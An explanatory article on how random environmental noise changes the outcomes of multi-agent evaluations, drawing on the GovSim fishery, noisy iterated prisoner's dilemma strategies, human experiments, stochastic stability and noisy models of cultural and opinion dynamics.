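# How environmental noise changes the results of multi-agent evaluations

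## What counts as noise in a multi-agent evaluation?

A multi-agent evaluation is a test in which several AI agents act in a shared environment while evaluators record what the group does. An agent is any program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. It may be a few lines of code, a neural network trained with rewards, or a large language model told to play a part. The environment is whatever the agents act on, such as a board game, a market or a lake full of fish. These tests are typically sandbox evaluations, which run in an isolated, simulated or restricted environment. The simulated world is often deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and actions always produce the same outcome.

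Environment noise is random variation in the world the agents act in. It can affect the world's starting state, how it responds to actions, what agents observe, and whether their actions and messages arrive intact. Outside evaluations, for example, orders go missing, sensors give wrong readings, and software tools time out. Evaluators who have seen a group cooperate only in a deterministic environment do not know whether it would cooperate in a noisy one.

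A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has seen. A run is one complete execution of an evaluation. A seed is the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws, so that someone else can repeat the run. Emergent behaviour is a pattern in the group that nobody programmed into any single agent, such as a catch limit that five agents agree on by talking. A regime is a qualitatively distinct pattern of collective behaviour, such as lasting cooperation or mutual defection.

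### A deterministic fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource that regrows. In its best-known scenario, five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. At the start of each month, each agent privately decides how many tons to take. The program carries out all five choices at once and announces them, the agents discuss the results in ordinary language, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody catches anything again. A run lasts at most twelve months. Later studies have kept the lake and changed other conditions. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the agents scores for how much they like one another, and *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) adds the possibility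 of bans.

Write S(t) for the stock in tons at the start of month t, and H(t) for the total catch that month. As long as the lake has not collapsed,

S(t+1) = min(100, 2 × (S(t) − H(t))).

Nothing on the right-hand side is random, so the same catches always produce the same stock. If the five agents each take ten tons from a full lake of 100, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, and the agents can repeat that catch every month indefinitely. If each takes twelve, the stock falls to 80 and then to 40, and in the third month the agents try to take 60 tons from the 40 that are left. In general, the group can take at most half the current stock without shrinking it, a limit that Piatti and colleagues call the sustainability threshold. The lake therefore has two obvious regimes, a sustained harvest and a collapse.

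GovSim does have one random step. When the agents ask for more fish than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish one at a time, at random, among those who still want more. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) rebuilt the fishery for learning algorithms in *Kant-Q* and point out that this is its only randomness. Since the handout empties the lake, the random step affects how the fish are divided but not how many remain.

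### The fishery as a stochastic game

Researchers usually describe worlds like this one as stochastic games, also called Markov games. At every step the world is in some state, each agent observes something about that state, and all agents act at once. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and on everybody's actions, and each agent collects a reward. Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, give the parts in symbols, for agents i = 1 to N:

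- s is the current state and s′ the next one.
- a = (a¹, …, aᴺ) is the joint action, one entry per agent.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ when the agents play a.
- Oⁱ(s, o) is the probability that agent i observes o when the true state is s.
- Rⁱ(s, a, s′) is agent i's reward.
- Xⁱ(o, aⁱ) is agent i's policy: the probability that it chooses aⁱ after observing o.

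In the fishery, the state is essentially the stock, an action is a number of tons, and the reward is the catch. Transitions are deterministic when every value of T is 0 or 1, and observation is exact when each agent sees the true state with probability 1. Environment noise spreads these probabilities over more than one outcome. The policies X also contain probabilities, but these describe the agents' choices rather than the environment.

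Noise also differs from uncertainty. Barfuss and Mann distinguish uncertainty about what will happen (stochastic), what is currently the case (state) and what others will do (strategic). A fisher on a deterministic lake still faces strategic uncertainty, because he cannot be sure that a neighbour will keep a promise to take only ten tons.

### Where noise can enter

Each part of the fishery offers its own opening. The noisy versions below are illustrations, not settings from GovSim.

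| Entry point | Deterministic fishery | Noisy version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting stock | 100 tons in every run | A random amount between 90 and 100 tons |
| Regrowth | Remaining fish double | Remaining fish multiply by a random factor near 2 |
| Stock each agent sees | The true figure | The true figure plus a random error, different for each agent |
| Catch taken | The amount the agent chose, if the lake holds enough | Now and then, some other amount |
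| Messages | Arrive complete | Some vanish, arrive late or lose words |

Observation noise is the chance that an agent sees something other than the true state. Action noise, which includes errors in the catch, is the chance that another action replaces the one the agent chose.

A small disturbance can have a large effect. Suppose the lake starts with 98 tons of fish and the five agents each keep catching ten tons a month, the most they could safely take at 100. The stock at the start of each month is then 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons, because the doubling that restores the fish also doubles the shortfall. In the sixth month the agents empty the lake. If they together took half the stock each month instead, it would return to 98 tons indefinitely. With a starting stock of 100 tons, the two policies would produce the same results.

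An agent's observations come through several channels, and an evaluator can add noise to each one separately. In the version of the fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, an agent receives the current stock, a label for its trend, a warning when the stock drops below 40% of capacity and another below 20%, its own requested and actual harvest, the other agents' harvests, and public and private messages. When the stock is near 40% of capacity, an error of a single ton can switch a warning on or off. An agent that sees only how much a neighbour actually harvested, and not how much it requested, cannot tell whether the neighbour overfished by accident or out of greed.

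There are published classifications of such disturbances, though mostly for agents that act alone. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, sort the environments of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and build examples from Atari video games:

- Type 0 is deterministic.
- Type 1 corrupts actions. If C(ã | a) is the chance that action ã replaces the intended a, the next state has probability P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ C(ã | a) P(s′ | s, ã), where the sum runs over all actions ã.
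- Type 2.1 covers random events outside the agent's control. In the game Breakout, for example, the ball has a 15% chance of bouncing off a block without destroying it.
- Type 2.2 is concept drift, in which the rules of the world change over time.
- Type 3.1 hides the state behind observations that the agent must learn to interpret, such as raw screen images.
- Type 3.2 withholds part of the state altogether.

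Noisy catches are type 1 and noisy regrowth is type 2.1. Misread stocks fit less well in type 3, which covers encoded or missing information more than random error. Messages have no place in the scheme because there is nobody to send them. The scheme is still useful because Barsainyan and colleagues stress that robustness to one type does not carry over to another. Type 2.1 events cut scores in Breakout to 15% of their baseline. Scores in Boxing declined less under the disturbances overall, which they attribute to the larger choice of moves and the chance to retreat and recover.

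### Variation from other sources

Two runs of the same evaluation can differ even when the world behaves identically in both. With language-model agents the obvious reason is sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Here T is the sampling temperature (not the transition function above), which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give an example in *The Token Not Taken* with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top candidate has a probability of 87% at temperature 0.5, 64% at temperature 1 and 45% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 100%. In the fishery, one different token may turn a catch of 10 into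 a catch of 12, which the other agents then see and discuss.

Piatti and colleagues set the temperature to zero to make their results reproducible. Even with fixed seeds, this does not guarantee identical results, because the machines that run the model add variation of their own. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes the contrary assumption as common. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that servers process many customers' requests together in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is and can change the order of the arithmetic. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model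 picks, and everything it writes afterwards may diverge. Evaluators can fix a seed but often cannot control hardware conditions, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes. Measuring the effect of noise added to the lake simulation therefore requires knowing how much results vary without it.

A lasting change in conditions is different from noise. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) simulates a fishery whose capacity stays at 100 in one version, declines to 65 in another and to 56 in a third. Five agents need 35 units of fish per round, seven each, but at a capacity of 56 the lake can sustainably yield only 28. The decline makes the world harsher, but it isn't noise because it follows a schedule. An agent can learn what to expect from noise with a stable distribution by averaging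 over many months, whereas under a lasting change its old experience misleads it. STORI's classification counts both as stochasticity, but it is useful to separate them in an evaluation because a group may cope with one and fail at the other.

A deliberate attack is not noise, because it has an aim. A group might easily survive the random loss of one message in twenty but collapse if an attacker deletes the one message that proposes a catch limit. Changing which agents take part is not environmental noise either. When Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to a settled fishing community, they changed the group of agents but not the lake.

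### Why evaluators prefer deterministic worlds

The most obvious advantage of a deterministic environment is that runs can be repeated. Hydari and Iqbal advise testers to freeze, record or replay the environment, because a second run against a live database or a changing website is a different experiment. Deterministic worlds also make causes easier to identify. In one of Rehm's experiments, agents voted on a law that could exile a member of the group. Rehm held the state of the world fixed and varied when the removal would take effect, which also changed what the ballot disclosed. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named an immediate victim and 55% of the time when the removal would come later. Because the state of the world was fixed, a good or bad fishing season could not explain the difference.

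Testing the effect of noise also multiplies the cost of an evaluation, since evaluators need several noise levels and enough runs at each to separate an effect from luck. Piatti and colleagues estimated in April 2024 that a single twelve-month simulation cost about $5 with GPT-4o and $30 with GPT-4, and they ran each setting five times. Five noise levels with thirty runs each would have cost $4,500 for GPT-4 in one scenario, compared with $150 for the original five runs. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, had roughly 70 hours of computing time in total and limited themselves to three runs per setting when they rechecked the original results.

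Cost is the hardest of these reasons to overcome. A simulated lake with noise can be as repeatable as a deterministic one if the program draws its disturbances from a seeded random number generator, and two versions of a test can share the same sequence of bad months. Piatti and colleagues defend simple scenarios as a way to study cooperation systematically, but they list the variability of real resources among the things their simulation omits, and they leave sudden shocks to the stock for future work.

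### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the theory of noise and cooperation uses a smaller world than the fishery. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Bharadwaj and colleagues use the standard payoffs, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

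Each player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. A situation in which each agent gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect, is called a social dilemma. The fishery is also a social dilemma, with five players and a fish stock that depends on past catches.

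In the repeated version, the same two players meet every round and can respond to earlier rounds. Bharadwaj and colleagues write it as a Markov game with four states, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The players' actions fully determine the next state, so the game is deterministic. Future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, steady cooperation is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 and constant defection is worth 5 + 0.9 × 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 14, so cooperating is better. Against a partner who always defects, the best reply is to defect as well, so the same game supports both a cooperative regime and a defecting one.

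Action noise can make a player defect by accident when it means to cooperate. If each of two players slips independently in 5% of rounds, then 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the rounds in which both mean to cooperate contain at least one accidental defection. The first occurs after about ten rounds on average, and the partner has to decide how to interpret it.

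## Why can rare mistakes undo cooperation between two agents?

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In a deterministic prisoner's dilemma, two such players cooperate forever and earn 3 points each per round. Now suppose action noise flips each move with a small probability e, and both players see only the resulting move. A player then copies the other's accidental defection just as it would a deliberate one.

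Axelrod-Python's *Include noise*, a page of documentation for a software library that runs such games, has a ten-round example (C for cooperate, D for defect):

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | D | D |
| Second player | C | C | C | C | D | C | D | D | D | D |

In round 4, the first player's move flips from cooperation to defection. The second player retaliates in round 5, just as the first goes back to cooperating, and they then take turns defecting. In round 8, the second player should have cooperated, but its move flips too, so both defect. From then on, each copies the other's defection, and only another flip can end this mutual defection.

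### Tit-for-tat in the long run

A pair of tit-for-tat players is always in one of three patterns. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points per round, alternating defection gives an average of 2.5, and mutual defection gives 1. One flipped move during mutual cooperation or mutual defection starts the alternation, and one during the alternation is equally likely to lead to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In the long run, the pair therefore spends half its time alternating and a quarter in each of the other patterns, which gives each player an average of 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25 points per round.

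Two tit-for-tat players average exactly 2.25 points per round in the long run for any flip probability e strictly between 0 and 1, even allowing for rounds in which both moves flip. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) treats the game as a Markov chain on the four possible outcomes of a round: CC, CD, DC and DD. Without flips, tit-for-tat turns CC into CC, CD into DC, DC into CD and DD into DD, so each outcome has exactly one predecessor. Because flips are equally likely in both directions, if all four outcomes are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. Flips also allow any outcome to follow any other, so the pair approaches this uniform distribution from every starting point. The long-run average is therefore (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

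What e does control is the speed. Let c(t) be the chance that a given player cooperates in round t. It cooperates if the partner cooperated in the previous round and its own move does not flip, or if the partner defected and the move does flip:

c(t+1) = (1 − e) × c(t) + e × (1 − c(t)).

Since both players intend to cooperate in round 1, c(1) = 1 − e, and the solution is

c(t) = (1 + (1 − 2e)^t) / 2.

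The two players' moves within a round are independent because they depend on different flips. One player's move depends on any flip of that move, of the partner's move one round earlier, of the player's own move two rounds earlier, and so on. The partner's current move depends on the remaining flips. Writing c for c(t), each player's expected payoff in round t is therefore 3c² + 5c(1 − c) + (1 − c)², or 1 + 3c − c². At e = 0.01, this is 2.90 in round 10 and 2.38 in round 100.

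If the error rate e is exactly zero, each agent earns 3 per round however long the game lasts. If e is one in a million, their average payoff still falls to 2.25, though it takes hundreds of thousands of rounds to get close. Even very slight noise therefore changes the long-run result, but it rarely affects the first few rounds, so a short test with noise can miss the problem as completely as a test without it.

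### Win-stay, lose-shift

Some strategies can recover from a mistake, including win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov. A player using it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. With the standard payoffs, this means repeating a move that earned 3 or 5 and changing one that earned 0 or 1.

Suppose two such players are cooperating and one move flips. The moves now differ, so both players defect in the next round. Those moves match, so both then cooperate again. The player whose move flipped earns 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation. The other earns 0 and then 1, which is 5 points less. Each mistake therefore reduces the payoff by an average of 2.5 points per player. Mistakes occur in about 2e of the rounds, so the average payoff is roughly 3 − 5e. At e = 0.01 the exact figure is 2.95.

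The table gives expected payoffs per player in a single round, when each strategy meets a copy of itself.

| Strategy | e | Round 10 | Round 100 | Round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.001 | 2.99 | 2.90 | 2.38 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.01 | 2.90 | 2.38 | 2.25 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.001 | 2.995 | 2.995 | 2.995 |
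| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.01 | 2.95 | 2.95 | 2.95 |

Without noise, the two strategies make identical moves and get the same score. At e = 0.01, their average scores are still close over a ten-round match, at 2.94 and 2.95, but over a hundred rounds they are 2.62 and 2.95.

Win-stay, lose-shift has its own serious weakness. Against a player who always defects, it cooperates every other round. It earns 0 when it cooperates, switches to defection and earns 1, then switches back because both players defected. It averages 0.5 per round, while the defector averages 3, as much as each player earns when both cooperate. Tit-for-tat loses only the first round to the same opponent and holds it to 1 per round after that.

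Boerlijst and colleagues work out when a population of win-stay, lose-shift players can resist such exploitation. A player who defects once gets the temptation payoff and then a round of mutual defection, instead of two rounds of mutual cooperation. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is better when 3 + 3w > 5 + w, where w is the chance that the game continues for another round. This would require a probability above 1, so the strategy is never quite stable. If the temptation payoff is 3.5 instead of 5, the strategy is stable for any w above 0.25.

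### Generosity and contrition

Another, more direct way to repair tit-for-tat is to let some defections pass. Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but in the version that Boerlijst and colleagues describe, it retaliates against only two defections in three, chosen at random. Retaliation between two such players soon ends, because each defection has a one-in-three chance of going unanswered.

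Contrite tit-for-tat tracks who is at fault by giving each player a good or bad standing. A player who cooperates is in good standing. A player who defects falls into bad standing, unless it was in good standing and its partner was in bad standing. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing. If one of two contrite players defects by mistake, it cooperates in the next round while its partner retaliates, and mutual cooperation then resumes.

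The next table gives results for all four strategies with the standard payoffs. The first column of figures is each strategy's long-run average against a copy of itself at e = 0.01, and the other two are for a long noiseless match against an opponent that always defects.

| Strategy | Average against a copy | Average against a defector | Defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
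| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 1 | 1 |

Contrite tit-for-tat looks best on both counts, but only because the noise here affects actions. It can fail when noise affects observations instead. Suppose one contrite player misreads its partner's cooperation as a defection and retaliates. The partner knows that it cooperated, so it sees the defection as unprovoked and retaliates in turn. The players now disagree about who is at fault, and Boerlijst and colleagues show that they fall into the same alternation as tit-for-tat, at 2.5 points per round. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from a misreading within a few rounds. An evaluator who tested both strategies with action noise alone would therefore rank them in the wrong order for a setting where agents misread one another.

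### Noisy tournaments

A strategy also has to cope with opponents unlike itself. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift when random errors sometimes changed a player's intended move. It used tournaments, mathematical analysis and ecological simulations, in which strategies that score well become more common. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Once the other players had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, restoring cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation.

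The way these strategies respond to mistakes suggests why the opponent matters so much. A contrite player facing ordinary tit-for-tat can end a feud that it started by accident, because it accepts the retaliation, but it can't end one that its partner started by accident, because it retaliates and the partner copies the retaliation. A generous player has a chance to end either kind.

Tit-for-tat owes much of its fame to computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In the second, 63 submitted programs played one another without noise, and tit-for-tat won. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tournament 25,000 times using the surviving Fortran code of all 63 entries. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repeats, and the runner-up, a program by Otto Borufsen, won 31%.

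They then gave every move a 1% chance of flipping. The average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and the ranking changed substantially. Borufsen's program came tenth, still ahead of tit-for-tat. The new winner cooperated in 61% of rounds, slightly less than average, while tit-for-tat cooperated in 70%. The matches lasted 151 rounds on average, long enough for rare mistakes to undo cooperation. By the formula above, two tit-for-tat players average about 2.52 points per round over a match of that length at this noise level.

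Borufsen's program resembles tit-for-tat but adds routines for escaping mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Those routines helped little in the original tournament, and Knight and colleagues suggest that several of the more elaborate entries were over-engineered for such a cooperative setting. In a larger field of 272 strategies, the best of the original entries came 16th without noise, 5th with 1% noise and 3rd with 5%. Knight and colleagues also caution that the noisy rerun is somewhat unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have built in error correction if the rules had mentioned errors.

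Similar failures appear in strategies written by language models. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested such strategies in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. When each move had a 10% chance of being flipped, the cooperative strategies written by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 2 points per round against each other, down from nearly 3, under two of the three prompting styles.

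### How people respond to noise

People can change strategy when they know that mistakes happen. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 volunteers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money at a Harvard laboratory. After each round the match continued with probability 7/8, so matches averaged about eight rounds, and no two people were paired for more than one match. A player who cooperated lost some points and gave the partner 1.5 to 4 times as many, depending on the condition. In the main conditions, each move had a 1/8 chance of being switched to the opposite move. Players knew this chance and were told when their own move had been switched, but not when their partner's had.

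When the benefit was at its highest, four times the cost, the experimenters also tested flip rates of 1/16 and zero. The figures cover the last four matches of each session, when players had some experience. Leniency is how often players kept cooperating right after a partner's first defection. Forgiveness is how often players who had begun to punish went back to cooperating.

| Chance of a flip | Cooperation, all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
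|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A flip rate of 1/16 did not reduce cooperation. Chance could explain the rise from 78% to 82%, but it is unlikely to explain the rise in leniency, and many players said afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an accident. At 1/8, cooperation declined, and an estimated 23% of players always defected, compared with 7% without noise.

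Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people used by fitting a list of candidates to the recorded choices. Without noise, about 14% of players followed tit-for-tat. At a flip rate of 1/16, that share was 4%, while 24% waited for two defections in a row before retaliating and 42% waited for three. These lenient strategies require a longer memory than tit-for-tat. At a flip rate of 1/8, nobody appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift at any of the four benefit levels, even though the experimenters had set the highest level to make that strategy an equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by abandoning it alone. Avoiding it was sensible, because in simulations against the mix of strategies people used at the highest benefit level, it earned 25.4 points per match, more than constant defection (21.0) but less than tit-for-tat (29.0) or retaliating after two defections (29.7).

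Noise mattered less when cooperation brought little gain. When the benefit of cooperating was only 1.5 times the cost, constant defection was the only equilibrium and the most profitable strategy, and players cooperated in 32% of rounds.

Errors also let an observer see how people respond to a defection, which stays hidden when two people cooperate in every round. Fudenberg and colleagues give this as a methodological reason to add errors. The main findings seem solid. FORRT's entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in an online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, which Camerer and colleagues made in 2016, and records it as successful.

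### When mistakes move a whole population

With two tit-for-tat players, one flipped move is enough to end cooperation. In a larger group it may take several simultaneous mistakes, and the number needed can differ between regimes. The theory of stochastic stability builds on that difference. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced the idea in 1990. In 1993, Young developed it for games, as did Kandori, Mailath and Rob in separate work. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the chance of a mistake approaches zero. Often only one equilibrium is stochastically stable, and the population then spends almost all its time there when mistakes are rare.

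In a stag hunt, for example, twenty hunters each choose stag or hare every round and are then paired at random. Hare always has a payoff of 3. Stag has a payoff of 4 if the partner also chose stag and 0 otherwise. If a share p of the group chooses stag, its average payoff is 4p, so stag is the better choice when p is above 3/4. Each hunter follows a rule: choose the option that would have had the higher average payoff against the previous round's mix, or keep the current choice if there is a tie. With probability e, the hunter does the opposite of what the rule prescribes.

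Without mistakes, a group keeps hunting whichever animal it started with, stag or hare. Mistakes can make it switch. A stag-hunting group of 20 switches to hare if six hunters make a mistake in the same round, because the remaining 14 are less than three quarters of the group. Switching back takes 16 simultaneous mistakes. At e = 0.05, six mistakes coincide about once in 3,000 rounds, and 16 coincide less than once in 10¹⁷. The group therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hare, whichever animal it started with, even though everyone would earn more from stag.

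In two-choice games of this kind, the risk-dominant equilibrium survives. Its action is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner equally likely to do either. Here such a player would expect 2 from stag and 3 from hare. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, find the same rule among agents that learn from rewards. The noise in their stag hunt arises because each agent updates on small samples of experience. When cooperation is risk-dominant and exploration is rare, this noise moves agents from defection to cooperation more often than it moves them back, so they spend more of their time cooperating.

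The prediction depends on where mistakes occur. Suppose the hunters err with probability e while hunting hare but only e³ while hunting stag, perhaps because they take more care. The probability of leaving stag is then of order (e³)⁶ = e¹⁸, and the probability of leaving hare is of order e¹⁶, so stag becomes the stable outcome for small enough e. An evaluator who adds the same error rate everywhere may therefore find a different long-run outcome from the one that realistic errors would produce.

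Waiting times also limit how far the theory applies to any particular test. At an error rate of e = 0.01, twenty stag hunt players would need about 29 million rounds, on average, before six of them made a mistake in the same round. At the same error rate, the gap between the cooperation rate of two tit-for-tat players and that of random play falls to half its initial size in about 34 rounds.

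## What do simulated populations do as noise is turned up?

Simulations can isolate the effect of noise by giving every agent in a large population the same fixed rule and changing only the noise level. These agents do not reason, so they cannot learn that errors are common and start to overlook them, as many volunteers in the Harvard experiment did. The simulations therefore show how noise can affect a group, but they cannot predict how agents that adapt would respond.

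### Axelrod's model of culture

In 1997 Robert Axelrod, who had run the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, published a model of how culture spreads. He wanted to know why cultural differences persist if people become more alike when they interact. Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues, in *Global culture*, added noise to his model. Their agents occupy a square grid and interact with the agents next to them. Each agent has F cultural features, such as language or diet, and each feature has one of q possible traits, which the program assigns at random at the start. The simulation then repeats four steps:

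1. Pick two neighbouring agents at random.
2. Count the features on which they have the same trait.
3. If they share some features but not all, let them interact with a probability equal to the fraction they share. In an interaction, one agent copies the other's trait on a feature where they differ.
4. With probability r, pick a random agent and a random feature, and replace the trait with a randomly chosen one.

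Axelrod's original model has only the first three steps, so its noise rate r is zero. The simulation is still not deterministic, because the program picks the pairs at random. Step 4 adds changes that no neighbour caused.

Without step 4, the population eventually reaches an absorbing state, which the rules can never change. This can be a single shared culture or a patchwork of regions whose agents share no traits with agents in neighbouring regions. On a grid of 50 by 50 agents with 10 features, one culture dominates when q is below about 50, and many small cultures survive when it is higher. With more possible traits, more neighbours are unable to influence each other from the start, because the probability that two neighbours initially have no trait in common is (1 − 1/q)¹⁰, which is 35% for q = 10 and 82% for q = 50.

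### From many cultures to one and back

The threshold at 50 traits disappeared as soon as Klemm and colleagues added noise. Without noise, a population with 100 possible traits froze into many cultures. At very low noise rates, a single culture took over the grid, even when q was far above 50. At higher rates, the population broke up into many cultures again, but these kept changing.

A little noise can unify the population because the frozen patchwork is metastable, meaning that it lasts if undisturbed, but a small disturbance can start a change that does not reverse. Suppose two neighbours on opposite sides of a border share no traits, and a random change gives one of them a trait that the other has. They now share one feature in ten, so they interact 10% of the times the program picks them, and each interaction makes them more alike. One region may absorb the other. To test this, Klemm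 and colleagues let a grid of 100 by 100 agents freeze with q = 60, changed one trait, let the grid settle, and repeated the cycle. The largest region sometimes shrank, but in the end one culture covered the grid.

There is a proof that the patchwork is metastable when agents are in a single row. An agent that copies a trait gains one shared feature with the neighbour it copied and loses at most one with its other neighbour, so copying never reduces the total number of shared features. That total is highest only when all agents share a single culture. On a square grid, an agent that copies a trait may lose a shared feature with each of three other neighbours, so the proof fails and the evidence comes from simulations.

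The long-run result at a vanishingly small noise rate differs from the result at zero noise, as it does with tit-for-tat. The low-noise result can take a long time to appear. Klemm and colleagues waited 100N² steps before measuring, where N is the number of agents, or 625 million steps for the 50 by 50 grid.

### Why the critical noise level depends on population size

Noise frees a population from frozen states, but it also creates disorder when its effects accumulate. In *Binary and Multivariate Stochastic Models of Consensus Formation*, San Miguel, Eguíluz and colleagues explain the outcome by comparing two timescales. Random changes occur at rate r, or once every 1/r steps on average. The population takes some number of steps, T, to absorb each change, either by losing the new trait or by adopting it everywhere. If 1/r is much longer than T, the population settles between changes and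 stays uniform. If 1/r is much shorter than T, new differences appear faster than copying can remove them. The crossover occurs where r × T is about 1.

Klemm and colleagues estimated T by treating every agent as a neighbour of every other. Suppose everyone shares one culture until a random change gives one agent a new trait. Once x agents have the trait, the chance that the next step picks one agent with it and one without it is about 2x(N − x)/N². The trait is then equally likely to gain or lose a follower. Starting from one agent, the expected number of steps until everyone or no one has the trait is

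T ≈ N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1)) ≈ N ln N.

For the 50 by 50 grid, N ln N is about 19,600 steps, so the crossover is near r = 1/19,600, or about 5 in 100,000 per step.

| Agents | N ln N (steps) | Crossover noise rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 461 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 2,500 | 19,600 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 92,100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 million | 7 in 100 million |

The estimate is approximate, but it predicts how the crossover changes with population size. When Klemm and colleagues plotted their results against r × N ln N, the curves for different population sizes coincided. *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (Flache and Macy, 2008) cites figures for 10,000 agents that also fit the estimate. A single culture emerged only up to a noise rate of about 1 in 100,000, and at 1 in 10,000 the regions dissolved into nearly isolated individuals.

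Larger populations tolerate less noise for two reasons. Each agent gets one turn every N steps on average, so at the same r, a population 100 times as large undergoes 100 times as many random changes between an agent's turns. Each change also takes more turns to disappear. By the formula, 25 agents would share one culture at a noise rate of 1 in 1,000, while 2,500 agents would be highly disordered at the same rate. Testing only the small group would therefore mislead an evaluator about the large one.

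In an infinite population, the crossover falls to zero, so any noise produces disorder. *Finite size effects in the dynamics of opinion formation* points out that an analysis of the infinite case would therefore miss the change between one culture and many. Even when a finite population shares a single culture, random changes eventually move it to a different one.

### Changing the details of the model

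The size effect does not depend on agents preferring to copy those who resemble them. Klemm and colleagues also ran a version in which agents copy a neighbour regardless of similarity, and with noise present, the size of the largest region depended on noise and population size in the same way. The type of disturbance matters more. When each disturbance replaced all of an agent's traits instead of one, diversity survived if q was above a threshold.

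The number of neighbours who influence an agent at once also matters. Flache and Macy let all of an agent's neighbours influence it together, each with a probability that depends on similarity. A deviant then can't convert its neighbours one at a time, and a local majority soon converts it back. Stable regions with different cultures survived over a much wider range of noise levels than in the original model. Diversity also increased with population size, whereas in Axelrod's noiseless model it decreased.

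Campos, Reia and Fontanari (2025), in *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model*, replaced the separate traits with numbers between 0 and 1 and made copying slightly inaccurate. Several large regions could coexist when copying was perfect, but one region usually took over when there were small copying errors. However, they discarded runs that had not frozen by a time limit, and such runs became more common with more noise or a larger grid. The single-region result therefore covers only the runs that froze. They expect large populations with continuing errors to remain fragmented.

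### The noisy voter model

The voter model has even simpler agents, which hold one of two opinions and copy one another at random. Without noise, a finite population in which everyone can copy everyone else eventually agrees. In the noisy voter model, agents also switch opinion spontaneously at a rate ε. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, shows simulations with 500 agents. At ε = 1/2,000, the population is nearly always close to full agreement on one opinion, with occasional switches to the other. At ε = 1/50, about half the agents hold each opinion.

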